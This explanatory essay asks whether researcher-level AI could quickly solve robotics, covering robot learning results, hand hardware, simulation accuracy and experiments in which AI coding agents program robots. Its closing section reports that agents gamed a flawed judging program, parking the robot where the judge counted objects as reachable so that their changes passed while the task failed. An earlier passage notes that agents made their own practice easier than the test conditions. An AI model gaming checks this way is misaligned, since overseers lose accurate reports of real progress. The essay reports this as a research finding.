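The best newer results concern the weakness that Rivière and Denain identified. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which nobody had recorded demonstrations. The company later found only two episodes in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some in a public collection. Without help, π0.7 made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after engineers trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, it could do the task without the person's help.

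Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings. The arms differ so much in size and reach from the robot used in the laundry recordings that π0.7 had to fold in a different way. It succeeded as often as expert operators did when they first tried the task on those arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience.

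In August 2026, Generalist tested whether a robot could learn a task from one example in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. The company placed a single demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, in the model's 30-second memory without changing the network. The robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and a very brief round of training, it succeeded 83% of the time.

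In one test, engineers showed the model how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot also swept with a banana when they gave it one, and when they gave it a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist did not find that scooping movement in its training data. The company calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest, and says that skills learned from one example fail more easily than those from longer training. Even so, Holson's estimate that each step of generality requires ten times more data may be too pessimistic for short tasks, because a model with enough pretraining can take some of those steps with almost no new data.

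On October 13, 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its latest models to other developers, who can fine-tune them on their own robots and find out how far transfer extends. Until then, most of the evidence for transfer had come from companies testing their own models.

### Age, data and the order of success

The state of robot manipulation still supports premise 2, that older skills are harder to engineer, as a broad comparison between reasoning and physical skill. AI helped to solve dozens of open problems in mathematics in 2026, while laundry robots still needed people on call.

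Among physical skills, however, the premise that older skills are harder to engineer predicts the wrong order. The circuits for moving forward are far older than primate hands or fine finger control, so robots should have learned to use their hands before they learned to run, but they learned to run first. Defenders can reply that animals gripped food with jaws and forelimbs long before primates existed, but even that kind of grasping is no older than moving. The amount of practice available and the physics of contact predict the actual order much better than age does.

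Manipulation also improved where training data was available. Holson picked tasks that he thought would need better sensors and hands, but a few hours of demonstrations were enough for an already well-trained model to learn most of them. This is what one would expect if the paradox reflects a shortage of data, as Physical Intelligence interprets it. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution found solutions so rare that engineers would need a comparable search to find them again.

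A weaker form of premise 2 still holds, because robots need so much data. A three-year-old has been awake for about 13,000 hours. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of data, nearly 40 times as much, and mastered only a few simple tasks. This fits Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms for movement, or Zador's view that a child inherits knowledge a robot has to collect. Either way, the difficulty seems to lie more in learning physical skills efficiently than in how long ago any particular skill evolved. A researcher-level AI that found a more efficient way to learn would make progress on most of these skills at once.

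However, Physical Intelligence did not try for the dress shirt medal because its robot's gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem that more efficient learning would not have solved.

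## Whether the robot's body or its control is the limit

Natural selection refined hands, skin and muscle as well as the brains that control them. If long-evolved bodies are as hard to match as long-evolved brains, a researcher-level AI would have to develop better motors, sensors and materials as well as a better control policy. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few years' delay depends on robots' bodies already being nearly good enough.

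Rodney Brooks makes the best-known argument that current robot bodies are not good enough for dexterous work, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and later sold thousands of robots to factories. He thinks the first profitable use of a humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, however much companies spend on training. Like the makers of humanoids, he has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

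### What fingertips feel

Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with numbed fingertips. She can still see the match, feel the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. But she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns a match into position. She eventually lights one, taking about four times as long. The experiment suggests that feeling in the fingertips makes handling faster and more reliable, though people can do some delicate tasks without it.

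The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and help a person feel shape and texture. Others detect stretching of the skin or the faint vibrations of an object that has begun to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about position and force.

According to *In good hands* (2024), an article from the Swiss university EPFL, steadying a slipping package or stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table can require a response within milliseconds. An ordinary camera takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so a robot that relies on one may notice the slip too late to correct it.

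### Why video does not teach forces

When Brooks wrote his essay, the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots mainly on videos of people. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores such as folding T-shirts. These videos can show where each finger goes but not how hard it presses, so a hand holding an egg safely looks much like one about to crush it.

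Companies hope that enough data will make up for this, because large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labeling and language models. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses:

- Speech programs cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each piece into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
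- Image networks keep neighboring points of a picture together and apply the same filters everywhere, an arrangement inspired by the visual cortex.
- Language models receive text as words and parts of words, and writing is itself a technology for storing language.

Sound recording, photography and writing let people in another place hear, see or read something later, but no technology can record everything a fingertip feels and replay it to another person. A company that wants such data first has to invent a way to collect it.

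One reader of the essay objected that skeptics used to say the same about language. Words refer to things a computer has never seen or felt, yet language models learned to use them well from text alone. Physical Intelligence's robots support this objection, since they have wrist cameras but no force sensors and can still spread peanut butter.

A camera is less useful when the hand is out of view, as in Brooks's example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognizing several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. He gave the example in reply to a reader who had mentioned Kim Stenger, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks said her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He also told readers that he was not ruling out robots with other kinds of sensors, so his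 prediction is narrower than his title suggests and applies to robots that learn from ordinary video.

The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* (2025), answers that everyone in the field knows touch matters. The Figure 03 humanoid has touch sensors in its hands, and the home robot NEO, made by 1X, can estimate its grip from the forces in the tendons that move its joints. Paxton concedes that demonstrations are still a problem. A robot can record touch during teleoperation, but it is hard to pass the sensation to the operator, so the recordings don't show how a person would have used the sense of touch. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the robot learns from its own sensors.

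Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried to improve the demonstrations. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimeters from their own, and the robot hand copies their finger movements. Its sensors record what it touches, and the person feels some of the force through the joints of the glove. Brooks considers this an improvement on video, though still far from recording everything a human hand senses.

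He also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right thing. A policy usually reacts only to the current sensor readings, while people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. If he is right, robots would need a different kind of controller as well as better skin.

### Robot hands in 2026

Comparisons between human and robot hands go out of date quickly. *And then we get the robots*, an Inference Magazine essay on whether powerful AI would solve robotics, mentions one robot hand with 17 touch sensors and another with 94. Paxton's later survey, *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* (2026), describes the Sharpa Wave, which has about 1,000 sensing points on each fingertip. It also has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements.

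| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 21 to 24, depending on the count | 1 in a simple gripper, 22 in the Sharpa Wave, up to 27 in others |
| Touch sensors | About 1,000 at each fingertip, 17,000 in all | About 1,000 on each fingertip of the Sharpa Wave |
| Weight it can lift | 20 kg for an average man, 50 kg or more for a strong one | 4 kg for the Shadow hand, 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2, both older designs |
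| Durability | Heals, and lasts for decades | Needs repair, often after light use |
| Price | | About $600 for the CRAFT hand, over $50,000 for the Sharpa Wave |

Whether robots match humans in number of touch sensors depends on how one counts. Paxton also gives a figure of about 2,500 receptors per square centimeter of human fingertip. This is far higher than Brooks's figure, probably because many receptors can share one nerve fiber. A sensing point on a robot's finger also usually measures less than the several kinds of receptor in human skin do.

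Robot hands have improved faster in price than in any other respect. The CRAFT hand, which university researchers published as a design anyone can build, can pick up a raspberry without squashing it. Paxton concludes that some robot hands now roughly equal human hands in dexterity and sensing, but that they are weaker, less robust and still hard to manufacture. He expects good hands to cost a few thousand dollars within five years.

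No robot hand yet comes close to the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, Steve Newman writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), a list of what general-purpose robots still lack. Some robot hands equal or exceed the human hand on a single measure, such as degrees of freedom. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, for example, but none has made such small sensors survive heavy use. Newman adds that controlling a hand may be as hard as building one.

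Durability may be the largest gap. In *Robot hands*, the founders of Kyber Labs, which makes robot hands, told John Koetsier that no robot hands were doing routine work and that the best ones "break all the time". They have a reason to criticize existing products, but Brooks agrees that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. Factories mostly use suction cups and grippers with two parallel fingers, a mid-1960s design that one German manufacturer sells in more than 1,000 versions.

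A robot may not need five fingers. Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid a three-fingered hand with an opposable thumb, and the company's Alberto Rodriguez told Popular Science in *Robot hands are becoming more human* that the hand can grasp almost anything his team tries. But grasping an object is often only the first step. Paxton says a simple gripper isn't enough to turn an object within the hand, hold long thin things securely or use tools made for people.

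### Why the motors that worked for legs do not fit in fingers

Better bodies also helped robots learn to walk. In *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), MIT roboticist Sangbae Kim says people had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but robots with conventional motors broke whenever a policy made a mistake. Kim developed motors for his four-legged Cheetah robots that give way under a blow, like a spring. These motors became cheap and widely available over the past decade. Kim credits reinforcement learning with solving much of two-legged walking, but says "the hardware was the enabler".

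These motors give way because they need little gearing. A gear ratio of N means that the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint. If we ignore friction,

turning force at the joint = N × turning force of the motor

resistance to being moved from outside = N² × inertia of the motor

With a gear ratio of 6, the joint is 6 times as strong as the motor alone, and a push from outside meets 36 times the motor's inertia. With a ratio of 100, the joint is 100 times as strong, but the push meets 10,000 times the inertia. A leg has room for a large motor with a low ratio, so it yields when it hits a curb, and the motor's current gives a good estimate of how hard the leg is pushing.

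A robot finger has no room for a large motor, and a small one needs a high gear ratio to grip firmly. That gearing makes the finger stiff, easy to break and poor at sensing force through its motor. Paxton describes two main ways around this. Some designers put the motors outside the fingers and pull on the joints with tendons. Others, including Sharpa, build very small motors into the joints and use software to make the fingers yield when something pushes on them.

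A researcher-level AI would face the same trade-off, because it comes from mechanics and not from the limits of human engineers. The human body gets around it partly by keeping the muscles that bend the fingers in the forearm and connecting them to the fingers by tendons. Engineers can copy that layout, but they don't yet have a material as strong, compact and self-repairing as muscle. Some groups are working on artificial muscles and skins.

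### The danger of falling humanoids

Even a humanoid with perfect hands could not help a frail person out of bed if it was unsafe to stand near. Brooks makes safety a separate argument. People store energy in their tendons as they walk and reuse it in the next step, while most humanoids keep their balance by using powerful motors to put a lot of energy into their legs. If such a robot falls, its metal legs can swing very fast and hit anyone nearby.

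Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. If every length increases by a factor of s, the mass increases by s³. A robot twice as tall is therefore eight times as heavy, and a leg moving at the same speed carries eight times the energy. Brooks uses this factor of eight, which understates the danger of the fall itself. The energy of a fall is

energy = mass × gravity × height

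and the larger robot also falls from twice the height, so the energy is 16 times as great. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

Paxton finds this argument stronger than the one about touch, but thinks engineers can solve the problem with lighter robots, soft coverings and less abrupt motors. NEO, for example, weighs 30 kilograms. A commenter who appeared to speak for the maker of the humanoid Digit replied to Brooks that two years was a conservative estimate for an industrial robot that could safely work outside a fenced area. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, told the commenter not to expect one that soon.

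Designers can also build robots without legs. Brooks expects that in fifteen years many robots sold as humanoids will have wheels and simple grippers. Newman notes that a wheeled robot can carry more and is less likely to fall, but cannot climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. The risk of falling therefore limits humanoids in homes more than it limits robotics as a whole.

### What people can do through a robot

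One way to test a robot's body is to let a person control it. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay argued that an intelligence explosion would make all robotics as easy as teleoperation. People can use an unfamiliar robot fairly well after hours of practice, so an AI far more capable than people should manage at least as well. It could operate the robot without first spending years researching robot algorithms.

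In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) to include the ability to use any teleoperated robot "after very little practice". A contributor to the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* says that if a cheap AI could operate a robot as well as a person with the same sensors and practice, making robots would become so profitable that there would be billions of them within a few years.

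If a person can do a task by controlling a robot, some sequence of motor commands makes the robot's body do the task, so the body is good enough for it. That is hard to dispute. The argument's other claim, that a capable AI would find the right commands as easily as a person does, is much less certain.

People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used teleoperated machines for underwater construction and surgery (Damon Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, a detailed study of whether existing machines could replace human labor, also covers recent collections of teleoperation demonstrations. Operators in these demonstrations do a wide range of light household and tabletop tasks, usually with grippers much simpler than a hand.

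Human operators can do many tasks through a robot, but some of them only slowly. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset has used NEO to fetch a bottle from a refrigerator, fold laundry and load a dishwasher, and an early NEO cooked a steak dinner under remote control. But in a video by the technology journalist Joanna Stern, which Paxton discusses, an attempt to load three items into the dishwasher took five minutes. Paxton also mentions a Sharpa robot that dealt blackjack under human control, a task that requires more dexterous fingers than NEO has.

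The recordings show very little forceful work or tool use. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* leaves open whether the robots are incapable of such work or researchers have not been interested in it. It argues that building stronger bodies is mostly a matter of ordinary engineering, since industrial arms can already carry up to 2,300 kilograms. But those arms are bolted to the floor, and building a robot that is as strong and can also walk through a house is a different problem.

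### What teleoperation leaves out

A human operator brings evolved motor skill to the robot. When she reaches for a cup with its grippers, she already knows how cups tip and how to correct a movement that is going wrong. Her success shows that the robot's body is good enough when a human brain controls it, but it doesn't refute the evolutionary argument that a controller with such skill is hard to build.

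Anthropic's tests showed that general AI models are still poor at controlling a robot arm directly. But *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* would not yet count these models as AGI, which it defines as an AI able to do essentially all remote work. Some remote jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so an AI that can do those jobs should be able to learn to operate a robot.

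That is plausible, but researcher-level AI is a lower standard. Such an AI could be excellent at research and still judge distances badly, as current models do. It might then have to train a separate policy to control the robot, and the argument would again depend on how hard that training is. But the training may not take very long, since Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has already matched expert operators' first attempts at folding shirts with unfamiliar robot arms.

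Teleoperation can also make a body look worse than it is. Operators see the scene through cameras, their commands arrive late, and they feel little of what the robot touches. An AI running on the robot would have no network delay and could use every sensor. If an operator succeeds at a task, the body is good enough for it, but a failure could be due to either the body or the connection.

Few people are paid to operate robots remotely, though many would do it for low wages, which could be a sign that the robots' bodies are not good enough. Speed explains at least part of the shortage. If a chore takes five times as long through a robot, the operator has to earn less than a fifth of the local wage for the customer to save money, even before the cost of the robot. An AI operator would change this calculation, because it would earn no wage and could work all night. Another contributor to the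 hardware-or-software discussion thinks robots are limited by return on investment, since people are still cheaper for many jobs.

According to the same discussion, hardware and software needs depend on each other. Perfect software could do a great deal with cheap hardware. When the software is imperfect, engineers have to add better sensors, softer grippers and more controlled surroundings. Because better software lowers the standard the body has to meet, it is hard to say how much of a robot's failure comes from its body.

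### How much work needs a good hand

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* estimates how much work would require hands in an economy that produces only robots, computer chips and whatever is needed to make more of them. It uses American data on what each industry buys and what its workers do.

| Kind of task | Share of the labor |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible to do remotely | More than half |
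| Operating machines such as cranes and trucks | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving about and working with the hands | 33% |

Half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can arrange everything around the machines. Another 32% is outdoors, and the remaining 18%, about 6% of all the labor, is maintenance and repair. The estimate excludes cooking, cleaning and care because such an economy would not need them, so it provides little evidence about household robots, which are harder to build because a home contains objects designed for human hands.

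The study calls Brooks's point about hands "largely academic". Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, two rigid fingers that open and close when the wearer pulls a cable. People with numbed fingertips can still hold a full glass without spilling it. Anyone wearing mittens can still do most tasks, though slowly and clumsily.

These cases show that a clever controller can make up for a crude hand, but in each case the controller is a human brain in an otherwise healthy body. The cable of a split hook pulls against the wearer's shoulder, so the wearer can feel some of the force involved. A robot with the same two fingers may have neither that feedback nor a person's experience with objects.

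The study itself identifies work that would be hard to automate. Workers have to find connectors behind panels and bolts inside cabinets by feel, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. Routing bundles of wires is also still mostly manual, although machines can cut, strip and join the wires. Pushing hard is a smaller problem, because a robot could brace itself by clamping to a heavy cart. A person braced against something firm can push about three times as hard as one standing free. The study's guess is that a few percent of tasks are beyond any machine available today, and that a larger share could be automated only awkwardly.

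Designers can reduce that share by changing the work. A robot could pull out a whole faulty module and repair it on a bench, where it can see what it is doing. New equipment could have pins that guide parts into place, so that nobody has to feel for the right position. An industry that rebuilds its factories can avoid much of the need for a human hand. Wiring behind the wall of an old house still requires one, so an electrician may keep the job longer than a factory worker.

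### Cotra and Lee on bodies, brains and repair

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about which part of a robot limits what it can do. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems and their robots could run the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on and keep growing in number. This is much harder than building a useful household robot.

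Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra's forecast also includes routes other than humanoids, such as superintelligent AI developing tiny machines based on biology, so the two disagree about more than robots.

Cotra asks whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" keep today's humanoids from being very useful, and leans toward brains. Companies already make thousands of humanoids a year. She argues that if an AI could control them well, the main uncertainty would be how many it needed and how fast production was growing. For example, if companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass one million in about six years and 100 million in about 13, assuming none wore out.

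Lee's main objection is that robot bodies wear out. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and it heals after a minor injury such as a cut finger. If a motor in the elbow fails every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, the robot is not worth buying, however intelligent its controller is. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots.

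Lee's best example is Starship's delivery robots, which have no hands. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles per hour. When Lee visited the company six years before the debate, they worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still uncommon. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits slowed their spread. If so, the delay has little to do with how long ago a skill evolved, since rolling along a sidewalk is not an ancient skill. A researcher-level AI could help design parts that last longer, but it would also have to make them cheap.

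Lee accepts that robots' quality, number and price can partly substitute for one another. Very cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs, and a rapid increase in such robots would change his mind. But he expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, because a robot bolted to the floor costs less than one that can walk and fetch its own parts.

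Cotra would revise her forecast if general-purpose robot control stopped improving. She also wants to know whether someone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, good hands are missing mainly because nobody has had enough reason to pay for them, and a controller that could use them would give people that reason. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, the lack of a good hand would limit robots even with an excellent controller.

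## How far intelligence can replace physical experiment

If nobody knows how to build a good robot hand at any price, someone has to do the research first. Premise 3 of the evolutionary argument is that robotics is hard because of the task itself, not only because of its human designers. That could be true because progress depends on physical events that no designer can speed up, such as an artificial skin wearing out. Aschenbrenner allows only a few years for this waiting, so his forecast depends on how much of robot development is thinking rather than waiting.

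### Where researchers check their results

The Inference Magazine essay argues that robotics may not speed up as much as AI research, because robotics work has to be tested physically. Developers can confirm that a new AI researcher is better than the old one by giving both the same problems on a computer, but they have to test a better algorithm for a robot hand on an actual hand. Each attempt takes as long as the movement itself, somebody has to put the objects back afterward, and a bad attempt can break something.

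This argument is stronger for new materials and hands than for algorithms, because researchers can test an algorithm on existing robots but have to make a new material or hand before they can test it.

The argument also does not depend on evolution. Batteries did not evolve, but a new one still has to be charged hundreds of times before anyone knows how long it lasts. The need for physical testing could therefore make premise 3 true, but it gives no reason to expect evolutionarily old skills to take longer than new ones.

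### What thinking could speed up in ARIA's projects

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has a program to improve robot hardware. Inference Magazine cites the program's projects as examples of the inventions that robots still need.

Three groups are working on touch. One has made a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in a single skin. Another detects force from changes in voltage across a conducting surface, and the third from changes in magnetic fields.

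Other groups are developing artificial muscles, because electric motors work poorly when they are very small. One group stacks layers of liquid droplets and electrodes, and a current squeezes the droplets to make the stack grip. Another has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but still needs a very high voltage. Three more projects would reduce the number of gearboxes in a robot, for example with clutches that send one gearbox's power to several joints.

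For a robot skin, the work might divide roughly as follows.

| Step | What limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Choosing promising materials | Reasoning, once there are measurements to reason from |
| Deciding where to put sensors and wires | Reasoning |
| Making a sample | Laboratory work |
| Measuring how the sample responds to force | Laboratory work |
| Finding out whether it survives a month of heavy use | A month of heavy use |

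An AI could do the second step very well, weighing the skin's flexibility against its cost and the complexity of its wiring. It could interpret the wear test in seconds. But if the skin cracked in the third week, someone would have to make another sample and start the test again. Inference Magazine expects very good AI to reduce the number of these rounds without eliminating them. If an AI needed two rounds where people needed five, it would save three months of wear testing, but the two remaining rounds would still take a month each.

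An AI could also test fifty designs at once, or use a machine that presses the skin faster than a working robot would. Faster pressing can heat the material and cause damage that normal use would not, so engineers would still want some tests at normal speed.

### How much faster development could run

A simple formula shows how much the physical part matters. If p is the share of development time that is physical, and everything else runs s times faster, then

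speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p) / s)

The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Physical share of the original time | Speed-up if thinking runs 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.0 | 2 |
| A tenth | 9.2 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 100 |

A ten-year project would take about five years in the first case and 13 months in the second. When half of the work is physical, even infinitely fast thinking would save barely more time than thinking 100 times faster.

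The formula assumes that the physical work stays the same, and most replies to Inference Magazine deny this. If better simulators, better-chosen experiments and more robots made the physical half run ten times faster, the overall speed-up would be about 18, and the ten-year project would take less than seven months. The disagreement is therefore about how much an AI could shorten the physical work.

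### How many trials it takes to show reliability

Some physical work is hard to shrink because it supplies the evidence. Suppose a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is 0.999^n, which falls to about 5% when n is 3,000. A team that sees 3,000 clean trials can therefore be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. In general,

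clean trials needed ≈ 3 / failure rate

If each trial takes two minutes, 3,000 trials take 100 robot-hours, or about four days for one robot. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in a million, the team needs three million trials without a failure, or 100,000 robot-hours. One robot would need more than 11 years, but 1,000 robots could finish in 100 hours. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that the trials resemble the robot's real work and that nobody changes the policy during testing. Running 1,000 robots for 100 hours each also doesn't show how a gripper behaves after 5,000 hours of wear.

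Engineers can calculate how steel behaves under load, so they don't have to build thousands of bridges to learn whether a design will stand. An AI could skip most physical trials of a robot hand if it could calculate just as reliably what happens when the hand touches an object.

### How accurate simulated contact is in 2026

Training in simulation worked well for walking, but simulators are less dependable for hands. According to the review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies that rely mainly on the shapes of objects can move from simulation to real robots with little or no adjustment, but transferring policies that rely on touch is still an open problem. No simulator perfectly reproduces a touch sensor's readings, and more accurate simulators run more slowly, which limits how much practice they can provide. Engineers often get around this by giving the policy a simpler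 signal, such as whether a finger is touching anything.

Measurements of the gap are rare. Another review, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), says that most writing on the subject attributes the gap to the simulator's physics without testing that explanation. It reports that a model trained on a touch simulator called TACTO estimated an object's position with an error of 1.66 millimeters, compared with 0.76 millimeters for a model trained on only 128 real measurements. It also describes a study in which engineers fitted a simulator to a real robot several times, with varying accuracy. The robot grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts with the best fit and in none with the worst.

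Even careful simulators leave out some physical details. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), a set of everyday manipulation tasks, reproduces the exact shape of screw threads but replaces the objects' printed springs with idealized ones with a set stiffness. *RoboSimStudio* (2026) is a toolkit that people and AI agents can use to simulate real tasks. Its users run a simulation, compare it with the real behavior by eye, and adjust the contact settings until the two look alike. An AI could make these adjustments much faster than a person, but it would still need to compare the simulation with the real behavior.

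A simulator with inaccurate physics can also teach a robot the wrong technique. *Real-IKEA* (2026) describes policies that learned to open simulated drawers by pinching the handle and relying on friction. On a heavy real drawer, this grip slips. When researchers gave the simulator accurate handles and realistic resistance, the policies learned to hook the handle instead, which also worked under harder conditions.

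A crude simulator is sometimes good enough, though. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), researchers modeled each point of contact as a spring that pushes back in proportion to how far it is pressed. They also varied friction and other properties during training. The simulated forces closely matched those on a real robot hand as it rotated an object, and the policy worked on that hand without real-world training.

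Other researchers combine simulation with a little real data. *ConCent* (2026) uses one real demonstration to work out how the surfaces behave where they touch, then trains a policy that keeps to this kind of contact. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict movements in simulation, then improves its predictions with real recordings of successes and failures, including touch data. Such a network is a small world model, a learned substitute for a simulator. According to Inference Magazine, it is easier to imagine very large world models helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine control.

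These results favor the optimists more than general complaints about simulation suggest, because one demonstration or 128 measurements take very little robot time. Simulation cannot yet replace real contact, but for some tasks a small amount of real contact can help a lot, and an AI could improve the methods that use it.

### AI agents that program robots

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how much AI speeds up work on robots. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment with eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and asked each team to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball.

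The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot's camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The other team gave up on the easiest way to connect after reading bad advice online, and the organizers eventually gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

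In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 work almost alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

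Claude was about 38 times faster than the first team and 19 times faster than the second. But these tasks consist almost entirely of finding information and writing code. Claude still could not nudge the ball back to the starting point, which requires noticing that it has rolled off course and correcting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience was able to program this. Neither phase tested whether Claude could train a policy to control the robot's legs.

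### Agents that run experiments on real robots

The most direct test of Inference Magazine's argument so far is *ENPIRE* (2026), in which Xiao, Xie and colleagues gave coding agents control of eight two-armed robot stations. Coding agents are AI models that write, run and revise programs on their own. The agents read research papers, changed the training code, tried it on the robots and shared what worked.

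To prepare the experiments, people set safety limits, recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, and gave the agents feedback as they wrote programs to judge each attempt and put the objects back. After that, the agents worked without human help. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimeter holes and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counted as a success even if the robot needed as many as eight retries.

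Three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two of them failed at the same task when they controlled a real robot pushing a real block, whose friction and movement varied from one trial to the next.

More robots helped, though less than proportionally. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins from more than 90 minutes to about 40. The robots often sat idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond, and in larger groups the agents also spent time reading each other's work. Because thinking took up much of the time in this experiment, faster AI would have finished sooner. Inference Magazine is right that researchers have to try robot algorithms on real machines, but these trials took hours rather than years.

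*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. For each physical task, an agent had up to 12 hours to write and improve a control program, and also had to learn to reset the scene. A person then set up ten new scenes to test the finished program.

| Model | Average score of the finished program | Average score when the model controlled the robot live |
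|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | Not tested |

The finished programs did worse than the practice had suggested. In six cases, an agent practiced until it had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes. Ten successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since a robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of achieving them. The agents had also made practice too easy. Opus 5 had to turn the T-shaped block by more than 90 degrees in only 10 of its 64 practice attempts, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

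Wang and colleagues traced 29 of Fable 5.1's 34 failed or partly successful tests to restrictions that the agent had put into its own program, rather than to the limits of the hardware. For instance, the program limited the arm's reach to 49 centimeters, but the arm could reach 56 with the gripper tilted slightly. Better reasoning could have fixed this on the same robot.

Astra's results also suggest that faster thinking would help. It did much better when it looked at the scene before each command, but these live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program.

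Physical practice still wore through the pads on the grippers, which no simulation had shown. When the researchers gave Fable 5.1 a Sharpa Wave hand, it learned within 2.5 hours to type digits on a number pad at more than five keys per second. It learned entirely on the real hand, and the researchers later found it hard to simulate that hand accurately.

### Why agents need trustworthy feedback

A robot can practice for weeks without improving if the coding agent that programs it gets a wrong account of why the robot failed. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Jiaming Wang (2026) ran coding agents for 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents added skills and installed other AI models, and many of their changes passed tests, but the robot never completed the task.

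The program that judged the robot treated anything within a certain distance of the arm's base as reachable, so the agents learned to park the robot exactly at that distance, where it often could not grasp the object. Nobody had told the agents that the robot could raise its torso, which would have helped it reach the top shelf. People made 113 repairs to the system that judged and informed the agents, about two for each of the agents' changes that the system accepted.

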